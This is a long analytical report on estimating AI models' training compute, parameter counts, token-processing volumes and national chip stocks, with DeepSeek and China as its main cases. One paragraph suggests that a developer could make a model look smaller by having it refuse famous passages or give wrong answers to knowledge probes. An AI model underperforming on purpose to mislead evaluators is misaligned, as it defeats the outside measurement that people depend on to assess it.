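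Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30% to 50%. The evidence for any such range is thin, since only 22 models in the data had utilisation estimates when Epoch AI analysed the growth of training compute. Suppose an analyst knew V3's chip-hours but not its training tokens. With the 16-bit peak and the typical range, the estimate would be 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes the right answer. With the 8-bit peak, it would be 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and even the low end, which assumes 30% utilisation, would be about 70% too high. Estimates made from chip counts in H100e risk the same error because those counts are based on the 8-bit peak.

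The two methods agree for V3, but DeepSeek supplied the figures for both, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If DeepSeek had halved both the token count and the chip-hours it reported, the implied utilisation would still have been 35%. Epoch AI considers under-reporting implausible because the reported chip-hours are, if anything, high for a model of this design. Satellites would have been little help in checking the figures. An eight-chip H100 server can draw 10.2 kW, and at that rate 2,048 chips need only about 2.6 MW, far below the 10 MW at which satellite searches become reliable.

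The figures are also easy to misread. Later training stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That total covers one run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The run used a small part of the roughly 50,000 Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis thinks DeepSeek could use.

R1's extra training was harder to estimate because the model generated most of the text it learned from. Epoch AI inferred from DeepSeek's papers that the main phase had about 8,000 steps. It assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, as in an earlier DeepSeek project, with about 4,000 tokens per answer. That makes 2 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Allowing for later stages, Epoch AI put the cost at around $1 million. DeepSeek later disclosed a cost of $294,000 on 512 H800s, according to Jacobs's *In rare disclosure,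 DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*. If both figures cover the same work, Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high, even though it had the model's weights and a detailed paper.

### When the model is only available as a service

An analyst studying a closed model can send it questions and read the answers, but can't open its files. Trying the service will show which kinds of data the model accepts and produces, while its size has to be inferred.

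Price is the most obvious clue to how many active parameters a model has, because a model with more of them costs more to run. But companies don't have to charge in proportion to their costs. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens written by R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which performed about as well. If price were proportional to active parameters, o1 would have 27 times as many as R1, or about a trillion. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's profit margin explains most of the price gap.

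Speed is not a much better guide to a model's size. Larger models usually generate text more slowly, but speed also depends heavily on the equipment. Zhao and colleagues calculate that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens a second for each user on a cluster with ordinary network links, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, which has far faster links. These are theoretical limits, but they differ by a factor of 18 for the same model. A fast service could therefore be running a small model, or a large one on better equipment.

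Benchmark scores can give a rough estimate of training compute. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute to models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches a closed model's score. This works only if the closed model's training methods were about as efficient as those of the comparison models. Scores are a worse guide to parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a paper by Li (2026) of the company Pine AI, cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. By that estimate, a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion on standard tests.

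Li's own method estimates a model's size from its factual knowledge, which better training can't compress. A model can't work out the year a small museum opened, as it could the answer to a sum, so it has to store that fact. Earlier research suggests that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from the well known to the very obscure, such as the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Li then used the scores of 93 models of known size to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores.

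To test the scale, Li left out each model of known size in turn and predicted its size from the others. The prediction was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. Li gives the 90% interval as roughly a factor of three in either direction, so the interval for an estimate of 1 trillion parameters runs from about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Some closed models refuse questions they could answer, so their estimates are only lower bounds.

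Factual recall tracks total parameters better than active ones, but the formula for training compute needs the active ones. A model with 1 trillion parameters might use them all for every token, or only 5.5% of them, as V3 does. On the same training data, the first design would take 18 times as much compute as the second. Price and speed depend more on active parameters, so they could complement Li's method. Li puts the uncertainty of estimates from price and speed at a factor of two or more. That may be less than a factor of three, but the R1 and o1 prices show that the error can be much larger.

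Another method estimates a model's size from how well it recalls famous texts. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models fragments of works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and recorded how often they correctly predicted the next word. Nearly every developer's training data includes many copies of these works, so differences in recall should come mainly from size. Across 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token, recall explained 95% of the variation in size. The method is designed to give lower bounds on size, and these held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models that Nikolić tested. For 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, the bounds rose sharply between generations at some companies and stayed low at others.

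Nikolić assumes that the developer isn't trying to hide the signal. A developer who wanted a model to look small could make it refuse to complete famous passages or get obscure facts wrong. Making a model look large is harder, although a service that secretly searched the web would do well on Li's questions whatever its model's size. Testers also can't always tell which model is answering. Li cites a test in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs that didn't match those from Meta's original weights.

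Li's questions can also help identify related models, which may interest governments more than the size estimates. Two models that give the same wrong answers about obscure facts are probably related. By comparing these errors, Li could distinguish models that share weights or have had further training from models retrained from scratch. An analyst could use this method to judge whether a rival's "new" model took a large training run or was an update of an old one.

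Published estimates of closed models' training compute can be very uncertain. Epoch AI sorts its entries into three grades, with 90% intervals that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is in the widest grade because it is based on second-hand reports of the chips and the training time. A hypothetical estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in that grade would have a 90% interval from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP. That interval includes both the European threshold of 10^25 and the Californian threshold of 10^26, so a government couldn't tell from the estimate whether either law applied.

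### When the model is secret

Analysts cannot test a model that nobody outside the developer can use, and open data gives only an upper limit on its training compute. Suppose that Huawei's whole Horinger campus spent 100 days training one secret model, though nothing suggests that this has happened. With the published estimate of 81,000 H100e, the training compute would be about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at V3's 17% utilisation and 4.2 × 10^26 at 30%. Uncertainty in the chip count widens the range to between 1 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

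An analyst who knew the exact training compute would still not know how the developer had divided it between active parameters and training tokens. The developer's earlier models are some guide, but designs change quickly. DeepSeek-V2, released in 2024, had 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion were active. V3 followed in the same year with nearly three times as many parameters in total but less than twice as many active ones.

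### What companies disclose and what spies could add

Company documentation can supply what the weights leave out, particularly training tokens and chip-hours, but few companies provide it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 kinds of disclosure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed the leading models of 13 companies as of May 2025. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The table shows the share of points that some of these companies earned for disclosures about compute and about the model itself, including its size and architecture.

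| Developer | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 100% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 75% |
| Meta | 22% | 75% |
| Alibaba | 11% | 75% |
| Google | 11% | 0% |
| xAI | 11% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 26% | 38% |

Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. The developers whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba do well at disclosing information about their models, but they publish their weights, so an analyst could have read much of that information from the files. Developers can also stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs gave its training compute as 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but withheld the figure in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford's AI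 institute, HAI.

Analysts can sometimes estimate training compute despite a low score. DeepSeek got no point for final-run compute, but its V3 report contains everything needed to estimate it. Companies also earn points on the index for publishing a figure, even though the figure may be wrong.

Information about hardware is patchy too. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Their software searched each model's description, research paper and code for signs of the chips used in training, and found none for at least 40% of the models. They also point out that Epoch AI's database of notable models records the training hardware for only 38% of closed models. Some of those records don't come from developers, so developers must disclose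 an even smaller share.

The Hugging Face figure may overstate how often developers disclose their training chips. The software treats a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, as strong evidence of Nvidia chips, but a developer might mention CUDA only to explain how to run the finished model. For a government watching China, the more important gap is in disclosure about Huawei chips. According to news reports, DeepSeek trained its V4 model on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but it doesn't mention the Huawei chips in its documentation. Ríos and colleagues found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, that disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Some relevant announcements exist only in Chinese.

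Covert sources could fill most of these gaps. A spy might copy a closed model's configuration file and its training logs, which would show the tokens, chip-hours and utilisation, including those of failed runs. A researcher on the project might know which other models were used to generate training data, which even honest documentation often omits. The documents that the EU requires from developers contain some of this information, but other governments don't automatically receive them.

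Analysts can cheaply check stolen documents by testing the public service. If a file described a model with 2 trillion parameters, but the service's factual recall suggested 200 billion, the analyst should suspect that the file was fake or described another model.

### Why compute doesn't settle capability

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, using all 405 billion parameters for each one. By the formula, that took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 11 times as much as V3. The software developer Simon Willison noted when V3 came out that the chip-hours differed by the same ratio. Yet in DeepSeek's tests V3 outperformed every other open model, including Meta's. An analyst who inferred V3's training compute from its scores, using the Llama models for comparison, would have overestimated it by a factor of 11 or more, and one who predicted V3's scores from its training compute would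 have guessed far too low.

Epoch AI attributes such gaps to better methods. DeepSeek V3's architecture has features that the Llama models lack, and its training data may also have been better. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a dangerous ability that took 10^26 FLOP of training compute this year would take about 3 × 10^25 next year. At the fastest rate, it would take less than 2 × 10^24, about half of what DeepSeek used for V3.

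Training compute is also now spread across more kinds of training. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of the total, according to an article that Epoch AI wrote with policy researchers at Google DeepMind. Developers now rely much more on reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation from other models. Even a small amount of extra training can matter a lot. R1 matched o1 on many benchmarks after extra training that cost about a fifth as much as V3's by Epoch AI's estimate, and about a twentieth by DeepSeek's own figure.

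The only way to find out what a model can do is therefore to test it. This is cheap for open models. According to Zhao and colleagues, a server costing about $10,000 can run all of V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second, which is slow but fast enough for many tests. Testers should run the weights on their own equipment where they can, because a service's set-up can ruin the result. Ríos and colleagues cite a test in which GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, scored from about 0% to 85% on the same science questions, depending on which company ran it.

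Test scores don't replace the other measurements either. A laboratory's compute is still a guide to what it could attempt next, and a score doesn't show how many copies of a model a country could run at once.

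## Measuring how much processing is done

Processing volume shows how much work a country's AI models are doing and how widely the country uses AI, which chip counts and test scores don't. Comparing the volume with capacity shows how much more work the country could take on at short notice. Suppose a company processes 10 trillion tokens a day on chips that could handle 40 trillion (invented figures). It could run four times as many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, without installing more chips.

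To turn tokens into a number of AI workers, an analyst has to assume how many tokens each worker uses. If each uses 10 million a day (another invented figure), 10 trillion tokens a day would support a million workers. But Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that one person at OpenAI uses about 100 billion tokens a month, or 3.3 billion a day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would support only about 3,000 people.

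### What companies count as a token

Token counts cover the input a model reads and the output it writes, but they can include tokens that take little work to process or that no user sees. *Cached tokens* are input that the service has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and stored in a partly calculated form, so reading them again takes very little arithmetic. *Reasoning tokens* are output that the model writes while working towards an answer, and companies often hide them from the user.

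Agents make these distinctions important because, as a July report by TechNode (2026) notes, one instruction can trigger several calls to a model. Suppose an agent starts with a 20,000-token document and takes ten steps. At each step it rereads everything so far and writes 1,000 tokens, of which 800 are reasoning. Four honest ways of counting give very different totals:

- 255,000 tokens, counting all input and output;
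- 30,000, leaving out cached input;
- 10,000, counting only output;
- 2,000, counting only the output that the user sees.

Companies also split text into tokens differently, so the same document can have different token counts in two models. Some totals cover only a company's API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software uses its models. Others include the company's own products. In May 2026 Google's *I/O 2026* reported more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month "across our surfaces" and about 19 billion a minute through its model APIs. That is about 107 trillion a day in total and 27 trillion through the APIs.

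### The published totals

The table converts the main public figures to tokens a day.

| Organisation | Date | Tokens a day | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2026 | 107 trillion | All products and APIs |
| Google | October 2026 | 46 trillion | APIs for its own models |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | API only |
| OpenAI | April 2026 | 22 trillion | API only |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 1.4 trillion | APIs of its Foundry AI platform |
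| ByteDance | Reported August 2026 | 180 trillion | Unclear |
| China | June 2026 | Over 500 trillion | Unclear |

Google's October figure comes from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whom Search Engine Roundtable quotes in *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). OpenAI (2025) published its older figure, 6 billion tokens a minute, at a developer conference. Its newer figure, 15 billion, is second-hand and comes from Huxiu's *中国日均Token调用量突破500万亿，统计口径与商业价值引发讨论* (2026), which is also the source for ByteDance. Neither OpenAI figure includes ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

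Microsoft gave its Foundry total to investors in July 2025. The investor Tomasz Tunguz later noted that more than 250 Microsoft customers were each on course to process over a trillion tokens a year. Together, that implies at least 0.7 trillion tokens a day, excluding smaller customers and Microsoft's own products.

Some companies publish only growth rates, which an analyst can't convert into volumes without a starting figure. The Chinese developer MiniMax, for example, said that it processed 20 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January, according to Huxiu.

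China's government publishes a national total for daily AI token use. The total rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion by the end of the year and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures in an article on the Fujian provincial government's website (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports a figure of over 500 trillion for June but doesn't name the agency behind it.

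These official figures don't fit together well. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports an official annual total that works out at 58 trillion tokens a day. Steady exponential growth in daily use from 1 trillion to 100 trillion would average about 22 trillion. An early surge seems unlikely to explain the difference, because officials put daily use at just 30 trillion at the end of June 2025. The annual and daily figures probably count different things.

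ByteDance's 180 trillion is 36% of the national 500 trillion, but Huxiu warns against concluding that the company does that share of China's processing, because the two figures may use different definitions. Huxiu suspects that both are broad counts, like Google's 107 trillion, rather than narrower ones, like Google's API figure.

Token totals are also a poor guide to economic value. ByteDance reports about eight times as many tokens as OpenAI's API, but in July 2026 its AI models were bringing in about $4 billion a year and OpenAI was bringing in at least ten times as much. The Decoder similarly argues that Google's token totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than real use.

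### From tokens to compute

An analyst who knows a model's active parameters can estimate the compute behind a token count:

**FLOP a day = 2 × active parameters × tokens a day**

For example, processing 10 trillion tokens a day on a model with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3, would need 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. One H100e can do about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP a day at its peak, so the work would take about 4,300 H100e at full utilisation, or 43,000 at 10%.

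The formula leaves out several things:

- **Memory limits.** A chip often has to wait for parameters to arrive from memory, which is one reason utilisation can be as low as 10%. Reading a long input keeps its arithmetic units much busier.
- **Long inputs.** Attention, the comparison of each token with earlier ones, added only about 13% to the arithmetic when DeepSeek trained V3 on passages of about 4,000 tokens. Its cost per token grows in proportion to length, so with 120,000 tokens it could be several times the rest of the arithmetic, though newer designs reduce it.
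- **Cached tokens.** Counting them like other tokens makes the estimate too high.
- **Peaks in demand.** A service needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and some stand idle at other times unless the company finds other work for them.

DeepSeek has published enough data to test the 10% assumption. In 24 hours in February 2025, its service processed 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were cached, and generated 168 billion output tokens. It used an average of about 1,814 H800 chips. Without the cached tokens, the formula gives 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 10% of what those chips could do in that time at their 8-bit peak. Including the cached tokens would raise the figure to 19%.

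Including cached tokens, each of DeepSeek's chips processed about 18 million tokens an hour. At that rate, the 140 trillion tokens China processed daily in March 2026 would require about 330,000 H100e, and June's 500 trillion a day would require about 1.2 million. ChinaTalk estimated in April that China had only about 1.8 million H100e, many of them used for training or other work. China can't have expanded its stock of chips 3.6-fold in three months, so most of the increase in tokens must come from smaller models, more cached tokens, better use of idle chips or a broader official definition.

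The same conversion can help test a company's claim. When the Chinese developer Zhipu tested its GLM-5.3-Flash model in August 2026, the coding service OpenCode advertised capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. Zhipu said all the test traffic ran on Chinese chips, according to Huxiu. At DeepSeek's rate, that capacity would require about 234,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of ChinaTalk's April estimate for all Chinese-made chips. More likely, the model has far fewer active parameters than V3, or the advertised capacity was never all available at once.

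### ChinaTalk's estimate from demand

The companion to ChinaTalk's chip count starts from the work that Chinese companies and agencies need done. It takes four steps:

1. **Inference.** ChinaTalk adds up chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendations, surveillance and other uses. Together they need about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. **Idle time.** It assumes that chips installed for inference are busy 55% of the time. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000 H100e.
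3. **Training.** It estimates that Chinese developers use 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.
4. **The whole fleet.** Installed chips for inference and training come to about 558,000 H100e. It assumes that these are only 20% of the fleet, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between training runs or not yet fully online. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

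ChinaTalk's demand article gives the result of the chip count as about 2.7 million, although the published components add up to 2.8 million. Either figure is very close to the demand estimate, and the two authors hadn't shared their results beforehand. The match is still only weak confirmation, because the demand estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last assumption. The demand estimate is 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. ChinaTalk also gives a range of 40% to 70% for how busy installed inference chips are. Together, the two ranges allow estimates from 1.6 to 7.2 million, so a chip count of 2 million or 5 million would have agreed just as well.

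The 20% figure is also an odd choice after the earlier steps. It comes from conversations and from the range people commonly propose. If those people meant the share of the whole fleet's capacity in use, the figure already accounts for idle time at installed chips, and the second step counts that time twice. The fourth step also double-counts the gaps between training runs, which the four-month assumption already covers. Averaged over a year, training keeps about 34,000 H100e busy. Adding that to the 237,000 for inference and dividing once by 20% gives a total of about 1.4 million.

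The assumption implies that about 2.2 million H100e were idle while Chinese companies rented chips abroad and paid smugglers well above the normal price. Some idleness is plausible. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. But those reports were about new capacity, and companies would have little reason to leave their best chips idle in a shortage.

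The first step has problems too. ChinaTalk's largest inference category is business use through APIs, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk derives this figure from OpenAI's disclosures about its biggest customers, rough guesses for other American companies, and an assumption that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. It converts tokens to compute at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. For casual users, it estimates that 300 million people using 1,000 tokens a day each need about 1,000 H100e, which implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour. Businesses may use larger models and want faster answers, but a 16-fold difference needs more explanation.

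Almost a third of the estimated inference isn't mainly language processing. Recommendation systems account for 30,000 H100e. Surveillance, military and industrial systems account for 45,000, which is the least certain of the estimates. A country could expand its video surveillance enormously with little effect on its token count.

### Where else to look

A government has five main sources of evidence about processing volume.

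| Source | What it can show | Main weakness | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Totals for a company or country | Companies choose what to count and when to publish | An analyst and translations |
| Market data | Which models customers choose on one platform | Covers a small and unusual part of the market | An analyst |
| Electricity use | How busy a site is | Tokens per unit of electricity vary enormously | Meter data or a source at the utility |
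| Cloud billing records | Tokens or chip-hours for each customer | Covers only rented chips and paid services | Legal powers and a secure data system |
| Intercepted traffic | Some output, and who is using a service | Misses work that stays inside the data centre | Signals intelligence and legal authority |

OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, is a popular source of market data because it publishes weekly rankings. It handled 47.1 trillion tokens in the week ending 15 June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*. That is 6.7 trillion a day, just over 1% of China's official daily total. Chinese models led the rankings, but customers who use a marketplace to compare prices probably favour cheap models more than other customers do. One new model can also distort the figures, as when Zhipu's test model accounted for 20% of OpenRouter's tokens in August.

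Electricity use gives only a very wide range for how much processing a site does. Servers drawing 100 MW could hold about 78,000 H100s, which would process about 33 trillion tokens a day at DeepSeek's rate, but only 1.5 trillion at the rate ChinaTalk assumed for businesses. Electricity data is more useful for following a known site over time. If the site's load rises by a third while its chips and models stay the same, it is probably doing more work.

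Cloud billing records are the most exact source when a customer pays by the token, because the bill usually lists input, cached input and output tokens separately. The records are less exact when the customer rents chips and runs its own model, because the cloud firm then knows the chip-hours but normally not the number of tokens.

If a chatbot sends each token separately, an eavesdropper can estimate the length of an answer by counting packets, even when the traffic is encrypted. In 2024 researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed that packet sizes could also reveal some of the text. Services can prevent this by grouping tokens or adding padding. An eavesdropper can't count reasoning tokens that the service never sends, or see agents exchanging messages within a data centre.

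### What developers use themselves

Developers' own use of their models is hard to see from outside because it can happen without customers, bills or public announcements. It is also some of the most important processing to measure, since a developer might keep its best model private and use thousands of copies to do research.

Anthropic's share listing prospectus is a rare public source on how an AI company uses its compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company spent about $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of it on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divided that sum. If a tenth of it went on internal use, Anthropic's staff would have used about a quarter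 as much compute, by cost, as its paying customers.

Token counts suggest that internal use could be just as significant at OpenAI. If a thousand employees each used as much as the person Axios described, together they would use 3.3 trillion tokens a day, about 15% of OpenAI's API total in April 2026. Most employees presumably use far less, but automated research agents could use more.

The boundary between internal use and training is also unclear. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1 included 2 trillion tokens that the model generated during its own training. Generating them required inference, but they weren't produced for any user. A developer could report such tokens as training and a similar number generated by research agents as inference, even though the chips would be doing much the same thing in both cases. Companies can also switch chips between uses within a day. DeepSeek, for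 example, moves some of its chips to research and training at night, when fewer people use its service.

### Work done abroad

A token can be counted towards different countries depending on whether the count is based on who developed the model, who owns the chips, where the data centre is or where the user lives. ByteDance may process tokens for Chinese users on rented American chips in Malaysia, and it is unclear whether China's national total includes these tokens.

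Open models cause the opposite problem. Bresnick (2026) notes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter is therefore no evidence of how much processing happens in China.

Analysts should count tokens by the model's developer to measure commercial influence, and by the location of the chips to estimate what a country could still do if it lost access to foreign clouds. Huxiu reports that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, wants to reach foreign customers through cloud companies such as Amazon and share the revenue. This arrangement would at least create a payment record in both countries.

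### The records that would fill the gaps

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose that governments ask the companies hosting models for their total inference volume and for breakdowns by industry and region. They concede that the totals are coarse and that the breakdowns could reveal commercial opportunities to competitors. As a precedent, they cite Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer its surveys.

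A breakdown by industry and region wouldn't show internal use or make the totals comparable. For that, a government would also need hosts to report every month:

- uncached input, cached input, visible output and reasoning tokens, each as a separate total;
- the model and its active parameters, if the host knows them;
- tokens for outside customers, for the company's own staff and agents, and for generating training data;
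- the country where the chips are, and the customer's country and ultimate owner.

When a customer rents chips and runs its own model, the cloud firm would report chip-hours and the customer would report tokens. Officials could then calculate tokens per chip-hour and question any company whose figure was far from that of similar services. Power meters and recorders on network cables could provide a further check at the largest sites.

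These records should be easier to obtain from American cloud firms than from a Malaysian company that owns its data centre. Under the US rule on remote access to chips, issued in November 2026, Washington may be able to ask for usage records as a condition of a licence. The records would still leave out small hosts. Stein and colleagues point out that anyone can run an open model on private hardware, which makes it hard to collect usage data at scale. A survey could estimate how much processing ordinary businesses do, but not how much a company or army does if it has a reason to hide it.

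## Combining the sources into one estimate

An analyst with an intercepted order, a satellite image and a company report for the same data centre has to decide how much weight to give each. The table rates the three sources on what they can measure and on whether a government can use the result.

| | Covert collection | Open data | Industry reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Good with a source inside, patchy otherwise | Fair for power, weaker for chips | Good |
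| Architecture | Good with a copied file or a researcher's help | Exact for published weights, rough for paid services, nothing for secret models | Good where the law asks for it |
| Processing volume | Fair, from usage logs | Poor, because public totals count different things | Good, but few laws ask for it |
| Speed | Hours with existing access, years without | Days to weeks | Set by the reporting schedule |
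| Cost | High | Low | Low for the state, plus audits |
| Legal reach | Mostly abroad | Nearly everywhere | Companies within the state's jurisdiction |
| Resistance to deception | Fair: informants invent and rivals plant documents | Fair: buildings are hard to hide, their contents easy | Poor alone, better with inspections |
| Can be shown to others | Rarely | Yes | Only within confidentiality rules |

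The ratings for covert collection are generous because they mostly assume that an agency already has a human source or technical access. Industry reporting scores best on all three quantities, but a state can rarely demand it from a rival's companies.

### Merging two estimates

Suppose an analyst estimates a site's IT power at 100 MW from images, within a factor of 1.4, and at 130 MW from a grid record, within a factor of 1.2 (all invented figures). The analyst must first check that both estimates measure IT power. Grid records normally cover the whole facility, so the 130 MW should already exclude cooling and other overhead. The two error ranges should also have the same probability of containing the true value, such as 80%.

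Errors of this kind multiply, so the analyst works with logarithms and gives the more exact estimate more weight:

**Weight = 1 ÷ (natural logarithm of the error factor)²**

1. The logarithms of 1.4 and 1.2 are 0.336 and 0.182, which makes the weights 8.8 for the images and 30.1 for the grid record. The grid record therefore gets 77% of the total weight.
2. The weighted average of the logarithms of 100 and 130 is 4.81, which converts back to about 122 MW.
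3. The logarithm of the new error factor is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 0.16. That makes the factor about 1.17, for a range of roughly 104 to 144 MW.

Combining the estimates is only worthwhile if they are compatible. With these error factors, two sound estimates should usually be within a factor of 1.47 of each other, and 130 MW and 100 MW differ by a factor of only 1.3. If the estimate from the grid record had been 200 MW, an average would have hidden a mistake in one of the figures, and the analyst would have done better to look for it.

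The method also assumes that the two errors are independent. This assumption fails if the company announced the site's power in a press release, the utility copied the figure into its planning record, and the image analyst, unsure which cooling unit was on the roof, chose the one that fitted the announcement. Both estimates would then depend on the same statement. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the merged estimate is accurate only to within a factor of 1.24, which is worse than the grid record alone. If the company lied, the true figure could be outside every range the analyst has calculated.

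The remedy is tedious. Analysts have to record where each figure originally came from, and count figures with the same origin once.

### Subtracting the sites already found

Analysts can roughly estimate how much compute they have yet to find by subtracting what they have located from the estimated national total. ChinaTalk estimated China's total at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. If analysts had located 1.5 million (an assumed figure), between 0.3 and 3.3 million would be unaccounted for.

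That remainder doesn't show that anyone is hiding chips. About a million H100e of ChinaTalk's central estimate is capacity rented abroad, which no search of Chinese territory would find. Other chips are in warehouses, on the way to customers, or at sites too small to identify by satellite. Errors in either number also affect the remainder. If the located figure could be off by 20% either way, the range widens to between zero and 3.6 million.

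The subtraction is more reliable if both figures cover only capacity inside China. Without rented capacity, ChinaTalk's components add up to between 1.1 and 3.0 million H100e inside China. If the 1.5 million H100e estimated for the sites are all in China too, the remainder is between minus 0.4 million and 1.5 million. The remainder can't really be negative, so a negative result would mean that the lowest chip counts are wrong or that analysts have overestimated the sites.

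Analysts can learn more by repeating the subtraction for each type of chip. They would investigate Huawei's customers and China's state-owned telecoms companies if the remainder was large for Huawei chips, and resellers if it was large for smuggled Nvidia chips.

### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

Figures for DeepSeek's chips have ranged from about 2,000 to 50,000, and much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things.

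The first public figure for DeepSeek's chips appeared before the company was famous. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a profile of the hedge fund that owned DeepSeek, described a 1-billion-yuan supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek's V3 paper of December 2024 then reported using 2,048 H800s for one training run, but many readers took that number for the company's total.

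In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated, without identifying its sources, that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. It thought that about 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, with H20s making up most of the rest. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's computing power, so the fleet SemiAnalysis described would equal the computing power of about 24,500 H100s, about half of Wang's figure.

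In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. The committee was passing on other people's estimates, so its report shouldn't count as a second source alongside them. The chips also weren't necessarily restricted when DeepSeek got them, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025. A US official told Reuters in June that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s, which had never been legal to export to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

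The argument then turned to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель на запрещенных к экспорту в Китай* recounts reports from December 2025 that smugglers had taken servers apart to get Blackwell chips to DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that in February 2026 a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how the government knew, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the American chips. The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

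When DeepSeek released that model, V4, in April, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips. This did not establish which chips it had used for the main training.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors for almost four hours in May 2026, and a leaked transcript spread online in July. OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* reports that he said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia "H generation" chips. He also said that Huawei had allocated the company 16,000 chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that institutions that invested in DeepSeek have confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but DeepSeek hasn't confirmed it.

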